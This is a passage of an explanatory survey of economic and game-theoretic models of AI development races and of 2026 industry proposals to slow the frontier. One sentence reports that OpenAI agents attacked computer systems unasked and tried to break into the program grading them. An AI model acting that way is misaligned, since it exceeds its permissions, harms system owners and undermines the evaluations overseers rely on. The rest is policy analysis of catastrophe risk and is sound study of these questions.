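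Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated market. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. Other economists have modelled compute prices and safety subsidies directly. Mergers also tend to raise prices and concentrate control of the technology, so a lower risk of disaster would not by itself justify them.

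Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see value in commitment. If one of the two firms in the example could bind itself to spend only 10 per cent on speed, its rival would do best to cut its own fraction from 20 to about 15 per cent, and the risk of disaster would fall from 20 to 13 per cent. Both firms would gain, but the committed firm's payoff would rise only from 2 to 2.2 while its rival's would reach 3.8, so each would prefer that the other commit first.

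A government could also enter the race with a cautious project of its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can improve welfare in some environments. The effect may depend largely on whether the project replaces a private firm or joins the existing ones. In the example, a public project that spent 10 per cent on speed would cut the risk to 13 per cent if it replaced one of the two firms. If it joined them as a third competitor, each firm would raise its spending on speed to 22 per cent, and the risk would hardly change.

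### How hard does each pressure push?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the separate motives for racing. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to research into more capable systems. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Otherwise, every lab keeps a business of some value and one also wins a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier than its rivals.

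A lab will accept another month of delay if the delay removes enough danger. Gan calls the necessary reduction the lab's hurdle, and shows that for a racing lab it is

*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the strength with which a month's lead improves the odds, and π the prize's share of the industry's final value. The formula comes from comparing what a lab gains from saving a month with what it risks. It gains *r* from being paid sooner and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* from better odds. Its own research accounts for only one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so the industry-wide reduction that would persuade it to wait is *N* times that gain. A common rule would slow all the labs together. Nobody would lose ground, the whole hazard would count, and the hurdle would be just *r*.

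The calibrated model has three labs, with *r* at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. The hurdle is then about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points, the hazard that each lab imposes on the others contributes 0.50, and the contest for the prize contributes 7.5.

| Case | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
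|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard from its research, but the contest remains | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab ignores the hazard to others | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, while labs under the common rule take 69. The contest's share of the difference in risk depends on whether the contest or the labs' disregard for the hazard to others is removed first. Ending the contest while labs still ignore the hazard to others cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If labs first count the whole hazard, the probability drops to 33 per cent, and ending the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The shares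 differ because the two pressures multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times the safety benefit to give up any advantage, including its lead in the contest.

### What the calibration rests on

Gan took four inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: three companies, an 18-month takeoff at full speed, a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe, and a drop in that probability to 40 per cent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Other inputs are assumptions, including a doubling of computing power every six months and a 50 per cent research share. None is estimated from data about real labs.

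Gan set κ to the value that would make labs choose the assumed 50 per cent share, so the figure for the contest includes everything that discounting and the hazard to others do not explain. Labs might also race because they underestimate the danger or trust themselves more than their rivals, and this method would count the effects of those motives as effects of the prize.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a hurdle of only 1.7 per cent a month would explain the same research share, and the contest's average share of the difference in risk falls to 44 per cent. If the probability is below about 12 per cent, discounting and the hazard to others push labs past the assumed share even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at between 5 and 10 per cent, though researchers would probably give a higher figure if they assumed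 a full-speed takeoff. The finding that the contest dominates therefore holds only if one already believes that racing is very dangerous.

In both models, danger rises with the number of competitors, but the models add competitors differently. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed pool of resources among more firms. In Gan's main case, each new lab brings its own computing power, while the industry's hazard at a given pace stays the same. Two labs in this case put 11 per cent of their computing power into research, three put in 50 per cent, and four put in 95 per cent, the maximum. If each new lab also brings its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as others join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, for one to five labs.

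Gan expects less from a single firm's restraint than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do. If only one of the three labs slowed to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals would slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the industry would get 27 per cent of the rule's safety gain. A smaller slowdown by one lab might even make rivals speed up if the prize was modest or there were many labs. More safety research would help, but labs would offset part of the gain by racing harder. When Gan raised every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk fell to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the same effort under a common rule.

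Complete openness would work better in this model. If every lab published its findings immediately, all would share one frontier and none could get ahead, so they would choose the coordinated pace without a rule requiring it. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals.

### When unsafe products cost money

The labs in Gan's model earn nothing from serving customers, so they cannot lose business by selling something unsafe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market where companies can lose business this way. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a booking chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. The supplier and the agencies can each buy extra safety training to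 make such accidents rarer.

Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the rest. Tsoy's formulas imply that, with four agencies whose products are moderately close substitutes, an agency gains twice as much from cutting its accident costs as the industry does, since half the gain comes out of its rivals' profits. In Gan's model, the desire to take business from rivals makes labs hurry. The effect of this motive on safety depends on whether buyers reward the earlier product or the safer one.

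Competition also lowers profits, so adding firms can reduce what each is willing to spend on safety. The supplier of a model may invest too little in its safety, because it has to bargain over fees and captures only part of the benefit from making the model safer.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, for which customers can't easily punish companies. Customers can react to a chatbot that gives bad advice, but they can't react to a disaster before it happens, and afterward the market might no longer exist. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that fierce competition should lead companies to spend considerably on preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality, but that frontier companies neglect research on catastrophic risks.

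Courts could make up for some of what customers miss. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first, with each liable for part of any harm. Full liability would make even a firm with no competitors too cautious, because it would bear all the harm while its customers enjoyed much of the benefit. If customers gain three times as much as that firm does, the firm should bear a quarter of the harm.

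Choi and colleagues find that with two firms, the right share of liability is not enough to ensure that they release at the right time. An advantage for the first to release can lead both to release too early, sometimes only because each expects the other to. Firms may also wait too long so that a rival will test the market for them. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the problem shifts from releasing too early to waiting too long. When the risk is high enough, neither firm releases early, which is also what they would choose if they decided together. But the model assumes that a firm can withdraw a system that proves unsafe, which would not help if the system had escaped control.

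*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed liability could deter developers from risking extinction, even though nobody would be left to sue afterward. The same failure of control might cause either a survivable disaster or extinction, and a developer cannot know in advance which it would be. The prospect of paying for a survivable disaster would therefore discourage developers from risking either. The argument is weaker if a failure of the most dangerous systems is likely to be unsurvivable.

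### Whose losses count?

The firms in these models would slow down if they cared about the public's losses as well as their own stakes, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note of their own model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Gan's formula suggests that a lab would choose the common-rule pace on its own if it weighed catastrophe 33 times as heavily as the loss of its own stake. Since a catastrophe could kill millions of people, a lab that gave their lives anything close to full weight would easily exceed that ratio.

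However, concern for the public does not remove the trap. If a disaster counts for 30 instead of 10 in the earlier example, four firms spend 16 per cent on speed instead of 27. But three firms still race, even though they now expect a loss where they previously broke even. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, even the risk of an existential catastrophe does not restrain firms competing for a decisive advantage.

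If a disaster instead ruined only the firm responsible, as a product scandal might, two firms in the example would spend 17 per cent on speed rather than 20, and four would spend 21 per cent rather than 27. Competition would still reduce safety, but no firm would race at an expected loss, because it could leave the market and be safe. The critical market size found by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore depends on the disaster being shared. Gan's racing speed does not depend on this, because a rival's hazard lowers what a lab can expect to keep but does not change the lab's best speed. If the odds of winning the prize stayed the same, the labs would race just as fast when each endangered only itself.

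## How does uncertainty change which strategies are stable?

In most of these models, the players know how dangerous the technology is and how far ahead their rivals are, and are unsure only of what those rivals will choose. Real developers may also be unsure how capable their rivals are, what their rivals want, how dangerous the technology is, and whether and when it will arrive.

Learning more about a danger can make restraint harder to sustain. In the RAND model, suppose two states think the shared loss *c* is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Players who maximise their average payoff act as if *c* were 2, so mutual restraint is stable and gives each state 6. If the states instead learn the true figure from a study before they choose, restraint can continue when *c* is 3, but when *c* is 1, racing becomes dominant and each state gets 5. Their average payoff falls from 6 to 5.5 because restraint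 depended on neither state knowing that the danger was small.

### A rival with unknown aims

When players have private information, a strategy is a rule that assigns a choice to each thing the player might know. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no player expects to do better by changing its rule, given the others' rules and its beliefs about what they know.

Alder and Birch, for example, may each be cautious or driven. A cautious player has the payoffs of the coordination game: 6 for mutual restraint, 5 for racing alone, 2 for restraining alone and 4 for mutual racing. A driven player has the same payoffs except that racing alone is worth 8, which makes racing dominant. Each player knows its own type and thinks its rival is 80 per cent likely to be cautious. If Birch follows the rule "restrain if cautious, race if driven", a cautious Alder expects 5.2 from restraint and 4.8 from racing, so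 it restrains. A driven Alder races whatever Birch does. The same holds for Birch, so it is an equilibrium for both to follow the rule.

If each developer had a 60 per cent chance of being cautious, a cautious Alder would expect a payoff of 4.4 from restraint and 4.6 from racing, so it would race. In 36 per cent of cases, both developers would be cautious and still race, although mutual restraint would have been stable if each had known the other's type.

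Better monitoring does not always cure this kind of distrust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. A disaster would end both firms' profits. Each firm fears that its rival is a type that never stops, and it learns of a rival's stop only after a delay. In one of their worked examples, counting time in years, a continuing race brings disaster after a year on average. If each firm thinks its rival only about 8 per cent likely to be willing to stop, the outcome depends on the delay:

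- If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, willing firms can both stop at once, though racing for ever is also an equilibrium.
- If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they race for ever in every equilibrium.
- If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow.

When two firms plan to stop together, each is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If that news takes years to arrive, continuing until then means years of exposure to disaster. Somewhat faster news reduces the risk enough to make continuing tempting, but is still too slow to reward a firm for stopping first. An 8 per cent chance can support restraint here only because racing is nearly suicidal, and firms would need more trust in each other if racing were less dangerous.

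### Knowing who is ahead

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how the danger of a race changes when teams learn about each other's capabilities. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

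The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At an enmity of 0 the teams do not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's win is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability decides most races and cutting corners gains little.

The table gives the equilibrium safety level, which can never exceed 1, and the resulting risk of disaster with two teams.

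| What each team knows | Safety | Risk if μ = 2, *e* = 1 | Risk if μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | μ/(*en*) | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | Leader: Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety level, *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain, *se*ε/μ, equals the expected loss, ε/*n*, when *s* = μ/(*en*).

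A team that knows only its own capability can adjust its level of caution to match. Weak teams cut corners to have a chance of winning, while strong teams can take more care. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) note in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that this case calls for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, whereas the ordinary Nash equilibrium is enough for the other two cases.

If all capabilities are public, the leader has to worry about the runner-up. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so overtaking would give it a payoff of just under *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win would give it (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is better when

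*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, that is, when *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, the highest safety level that does not make overtaking worthwhile for the runner-up, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 when *e* is 1 and 0.5 when *e* is 0.4. The runner-up loses, but it keeps its safety low enough to stay just behind, which prevents the leader from being more careful. If neither is ahead, the winner's safety is zero and disaster is certain.

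Public knowledge can raise the risk because in a close race the smallest cut in safety decides the winner, and both teams know it. When teams know only their own capabilities, a reckless winner is rarer, since a weak team usually wins only if every other team is weak too. The last column of the table shows an exception, where μ is so low that every team counts as weak. In that case, a team that could see it had a clear lead would take more care than one that had to guess. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that public information can be safer than private information when both μ and *e* are low.

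In this model, extra teams usually add to the danger, except when capabilities are private and matter a lot. In that case, with *e* at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because a weak and reckless team seldom beats four others.

Enmity is easier to change than capability. Bova and colleagues have every team pledge to donate part of the prize if it wins. If each team pledges half and values donated money at 80 per cent of money it keeps, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.56. A leader who is 0.2 ahead then chooses a safety level of 0.36 instead of 0.2. Bova and colleagues also find that teams would rarely want to withdraw from such a pledge after learning each other's capabilities.

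### How much of a race is luck?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model of two states, a state whose score is *g* higher than its rival's wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*mg*)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a score advantage of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6 and 98 per cent when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

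If luck plays even a small part in who wins, disaster is no longer certain between equally capable states, because a small cut in safety no longer guarantees victory and each state has less reason to make one. The equations imply that two equally capable states that know each other's capability will each choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1. With *e* at 0.9, this level is 0.11 when *m* is 20 and 0.37 when *m* is 6, and both states choose full safety once *m* falls to about 2.2.

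Luck also affects whether public or private information is riskier. In their main worked case, Emery-Xu and colleagues find public information riskier only when *m* is above 6. Below that, it is safer on balance for states to know how their capabilities compare. A state that learns it is far behind stops cutting corners for a race it will probably lose, and this benefit outweighs the danger when two states learn that they are close. Complete ignorance, in which states do not know even their own capability, is never riskier than private information.

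Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds within two years. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Public information can also speed up a race if the gap is small. After Sputnik's launch in October 1957, the United States knew it was narrowly behind, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme that had been a low priority.

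These cases make the mechanisms plausible but don't test them well. The model is about accidents from hurried development, while the missile case is mainly about how many weapons a country built. Khrushchev was also bluffing, and states in the model cannot bluff because they either know a capability or do not. AI developers can also mislead rivals by keeping their strongest models private for a time. A government that wanted to calm a race by revealing its position would have to convince its rivals that what it revealed was true.

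The model suggests when disclosure might help. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end.

### Waiting to find out

Doubt about whether and when a technology will arrive can slow a race for the same reason. In 1939 and 1940, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain about how to build one. The United States then spent heavily on the bomb and put relatively less into safety. Technological uncertainty has a similar effect in Roussel and colleagues' model.

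Real options theory gives economists another reason to expect uncertainty to slow investment. When a decision is hard to reverse and a firm can postpone it while learning more, a wider range of possible outcomes makes waiting more valuable. For example, launching a system might be equally likely to gain a developer 10 or lose it 8, and a year of testing might show which. Launching now is worth 1 on average, while waiting and launching only if the results are good is worth 5, ignoring any losses from delay. If the possible gain and loss were 20 and 18, launching now would still be worth 1, but waiting would be worth 10.

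A rival makes waiting less attractive because it may take the prize first. In the first example, waiting is still better unless the chance of this is above 80 per cent. But this assumes that the rival's mistakes wouldn't harm the developer who waits.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, drops that assumption. The first developer to launch pays a cost *I* and gets a prize *V* if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both developers lose *D*. In a winner-takes-all race, the average payoffs are

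launching first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

following: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it does not affect which is larger. A developer therefore prefers to launch first whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

For example, suppose *V* is 30, π is 0.8, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. Launching first is worth −6 and following is worth −20, so the developer launches even though it expects to lose. If *D* were 1,000, the payoffs would be −186 and −200, and it would still launch. Tan calls the range of prizes for which a developer launches at an expected loss the "suicide region". When *D* is 100, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5. A larger *D* raises only the upper limit, so the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

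The comparison assumes both launches happen at the same time. But in Tan's model, π rises as safety research continues, so a rival that launches later launches a safer system. Suppose that if the developer holds back, its rival will launch next year, when π will be 0.85. Following is then worth −15 if *D* is 100 and −150 if *D* is 1,000. The developer still launches in the first case but does better to hold back in the second. The catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison, so a large enough one deters the developer from launching.

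So the result depends on what a developer knows about its rival's timing. If Alder knew that Birch would launch on 1 June, Alder would do better to launch on 31 May, since one more day of safety research adds little. Birch would expect this and choose 30 May. The launch date would keep getting earlier until the prize was barely worth launching for, and Tan's conclusion would hold for all but the largest catastrophes.

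Alder cannot time its launch to come just before Birch's if it does not know when Birch will launch. If safety improves by 5 percentage points a year, each year of delay raises the value of Alder's launch by 6.5 when *D* is 100. Alder loses 14 if Birch launches first. Waiting a little longer is therefore worthwhile if Alder expects Birch's launch to be more than about two years away. When *D* is 1,000, waiting is worthwhile if Alder expects Birch's launch to be more than about three months away.

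Tan accepts part of this when discussing verification. A leader that is sure its rival cannot launch for a long time can put safety first, but a laggard that sees its rival close to launching may rush out an unsafe system. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, safety research catches up while firms pause, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium if the hazard is high enough.

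The disagreement affects whether a smaller AI disaster would slow the race. Tan argues that such a "warning shot" would not do so by itself, because it would only raise estimates of *D*. But if waiting makes everyone safer, a higher estimate of *D* can slow developers who do not think a rival is about to launch.

### When one optimist is enough

Developers may also see the same evidence and judge the danger differently. Suppose five developers could each release the same unsafe system, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one judges it safe is 41 per cent. With ten developers, it would be 65 per cent.

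*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that if anyone can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the result. This happens even among people who care only about the common good.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder may have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding lower. A developer could make a similar correction. Suppose a system is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, and each of the five developers judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. A developer who alone thinks the system is safe, and knows that the other four disagree, should put the chance that it is safe at about one in 700.

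The figures hold only if developers make errors independently, and developers who rely on the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors always coincided, the chance of a wrongful release would fall from 41 to 10 per cent, but they would also learn nothing new from agreeing with each other. A developer may also struggle to tell whether its rivals are holding back because they see a danger or because their product is not ready.

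Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should lean towards conforming with the group. If release required three of the five developers to judge the system safe, the chance of a wrongful release would fall to 0.9 per cent. Requiring all five to agree would almost eliminate that chance, but if each developer had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, the rule would block a safe system 41 per cent of the time. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit the historical record does not clearly favour conformity.

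Tan uses the same name for a somewhat different problem. Suppose a developer thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. It believes that launching first lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 when *D* is 100. That alone would cover the launch cost in the earlier example, so the developer would launch even if the prize were worth nothing. Unlike the optimist that Bostrom and colleagues describe, this developer may think its own launch is a bad gamble but its rival's would be worse. If both developers think this way, at least one is wrong, and a larger *D* makes both more eager to go first.

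### When nobody agrees on the odds

All these results depend on probabilities, and experts disagree widely about the danger of advanced AI. Sometimes this does not matter, because a dominant strategy is best whatever a player believes about its rival. People with different estimates can also agree on what to do if every serious estimate falls on the same side of a threshold. In the RAND model, the threshold for a state that puts *c* at 16 is a 10 per cent chance that its rival will show restraint, so two officials who put that chance at 30 and 70 per cent could still agree.

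When estimates fall on both sides, a planner can look for a choice that will not turn out to be a very bad one. One method compares "regret", the gap between how an option performs and how the best option would have performed if the planner had known the truth. Imagine three policies and two possibilities, with these risks of catastrophe:

| Policy | If safety research works well | If it works badly | Largest regret |
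|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on safety research | 10% | 50% | 20 points |
| Slow development | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Do some of each | 13% | 36% | 6 points |

The mixed policy is never the best, but its largest regret is smaller than that of any other policy, and the planner can work this out without estimating how likely safety research is to succeed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies this method to rules that fix how much computing power goes to research, safety and customers before anyone knows how productive safety work will be. The answer depends on which possibilities the planner includes, so people who disagree about the odds may also disagree about which possibilities to include.

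Tan offers a simpler argument for caution when the size and probability of a catastrophe are unknown. The benefits lost through delay are finite and a society can often recover them later, but it cannot recover from ruin. This supports erring towards delay when one authority decides for everyone. A state or company in a race also has to consider how rivals will interpret its precautions. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another.

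For a single competitor, planning for the worst can even favour racing. In the coordination game, racing guarantees Alder at least 4, while restraint could leave it with 2, so Alder will race if it plans for the worst case instead of guessing what its rival will do. In chicken, where mutual racing yields 0, the same reasoning leads to restraint, which guarantees 2. Planning for the worst therefore favours restraint only when mutual racing is worse for a developer than being left behind.

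## Can rivals keep to a safe pace without a government?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the AI industry to slow down. He wanted companies to keep training new models, but only as fast as they could make them safe and outside evaluators could confirm it. His reasons were that AI systems had been speeding up the development of their own successors since about the summer, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and had tried to break into the program that was grading them. Under his plan, each company would first give evaluators the same access as its own employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China.

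The idea already had support inside the industry. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the September essay the day it appeared and promised to admit evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) also named Elon Musk, the owner of SpaceXAI, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella as supporters, but noted that the supporters did not all have the same plan.

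Smaller developers suspected the leaders of protecting their own advantage. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Toronto company Cohere, told NPR that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the lead of the few labs with the most computing power and capital. Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepted that a commercial race is dangerous but opposed letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan from the company that was winning. President Trump called the fears overblown and wrote that only China was happy about them. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, saw an attempt to hold back China's AI.

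On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These measures cover how companies check their models but not how fast they develop them. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was outlining legislation that would include speed limits. Until such a law passes, a slowdown will last only if each company finds keeping to it worthwhile.

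### A threshold that moves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which appeared 12 days after Amodei's essay, asks when that would happen. In it, the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that care only about their own profits. At every moment, each firm picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so pausing doesn't change it. The frontier is the capability of the more capable firm.

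A safety threshold represents how much capability researchers and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any time while the frontier is above the threshold, but not while it is at or below it. The danger lasts until the threshold catches up, even if both firms have paused. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, level with the threshold.

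Profits give the firms a reason to hurry. A firm's profit grows at α times its own speed and shrinks at β times its rival's speed. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. Development costs nothing, and the firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose that α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is 0.5, and that the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, which means a 59 per cent chance of disaster within one unit of time. Both firms start level on the threshold. If both pace for ever, their profits grow at a rate of *g*(α − β), or 0.5, and the present value of each firm, as a multiple of its starting profit per unit of time, is

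1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.40.

If both race, profits grow twice as fast, but the hazard acts like extra discounting. Each firm is worth

1/(*r* − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1/2.9 = 0.345.

Both firms would rather pace, but a firm that is certain its rival will race does best to race too. If the two are level, slowing down does not improve safety, because the rival will push the frontier past the threshold anyway. If the firm is slightly ahead, it can hold the frontier at the threshold until its rival catches up, but its lead shrinks in the meantime. Even if the rival never caught up, a leader that paced would be worth only 1/(*r* + β − *gα*), or 0.333, which is less than the 0.345 from racing.

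Whether racing and pacing are stable therefore depends on how the value of a joint race compares with 0.40 and 0.333. The table shows this comparison at three levels of hazard.

| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces against a racer | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.417 | 0.333 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.345 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.313 | 0.333 | Pacing only |

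In general, only racing is stable when the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.5 here. Only pacing is stable when the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, which is 1. Between these cutoffs, both are stable. If the hazard grows as the frontier pulls away from the threshold, the cutoffs apply to the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the growing hazard.

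Below the lower cutoff, the firms face no dilemma because both prefer to race, though other people may not want them to. If the hazard is constant, firms that race forever are certain to cause a disaster eventually, and they accept this because they discount later earnings. Between the cutoffs, the firms are in a coordination game.

The effect of safety research depends on what it improves. If it raises the threshold *g* from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing is no longer stable at a hazard of 0.9. If it instead cuts the hazard beyond the threshold from 0.9 to 0.4, pacing is no longer stable. Fudenberg and Koh also find that patience favours pacing when the hazard grows with distance, because the greatest danger then comes late in a race.

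### Threats that a firm would carry out

A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose Birch vows that if Alder ever races, Birch will release a model that would ruin both firms. If Alder believes the vow, it holds back, Birch never has to act, and neither can gain by changing course alone. But if Alder did race, Birch would not want to ruin itself. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because each player's strategy must remain a best response after every possible history, including those that would never occur if everyone followed the equilibrium.

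A Markov perfect equilibrium passes the same test with simpler strategies, in which each player's choice depends only on the current state, here the two capabilities and the threshold. Firms must behave the same way after any two histories that lead to the same state, so they cannot punish a rival for how that state was reached.

The cutoffs above come from Markov perfect equilibria. Pacing can survive in these equilibria without punishment because a firm that falls behind always races to catch up. If Alder starts racing when the two firms are level, Birch immediately races too, so Alder never gets a useful lead and both end up with the 0.345 they would get from a joint race.

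Whether the firms pace themselves may depend on where they start. If they are level with each other but already above the threshold, both pause until the threshold catches up, provided that the gap is small. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give a limit of about 0.06 in the example, a distance that two racing firms would cover in an eighth of a time unit. If the gap is larger, both race forever, because the lost growth and exposure to disaster while waiting would outweigh the benefit. Amodei's plan is to slow development without halting it. If AI has already passed what its developers can handle, slowing to speed *g* would only keep the danger constant, and the firms in the model would have to stop for a while to remove it.

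A firm that is ahead must also be willing to lose its lead. In the example, a leader on the threshold will wait for its rival if its lead is below about 0.29, the point at which it earns 2.4 times as much as the rival. With a larger lead, it prefers to keep racing.

In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, followers go at full speed until they are level with the leader, so this kind of pacing differs from the freeze that smaller companies fear. David Bellamy, a scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, told NPR that its model was about six months behind the best and that an industry-wide freeze would let the owner of today's strongest model dominate the market. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage, but a leader that paced as Fudenberg and Koh describe would lose some of that advantage. An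 arrangement that also held back the followers would justify Bellamy's complaint.

Leading developers sometimes stop alone. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had paused training on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks. OpenAI may have paused because it expected its rivals to do the same, but a company would also stop to fix a fault that threatened its own business.

### Punishment by racing

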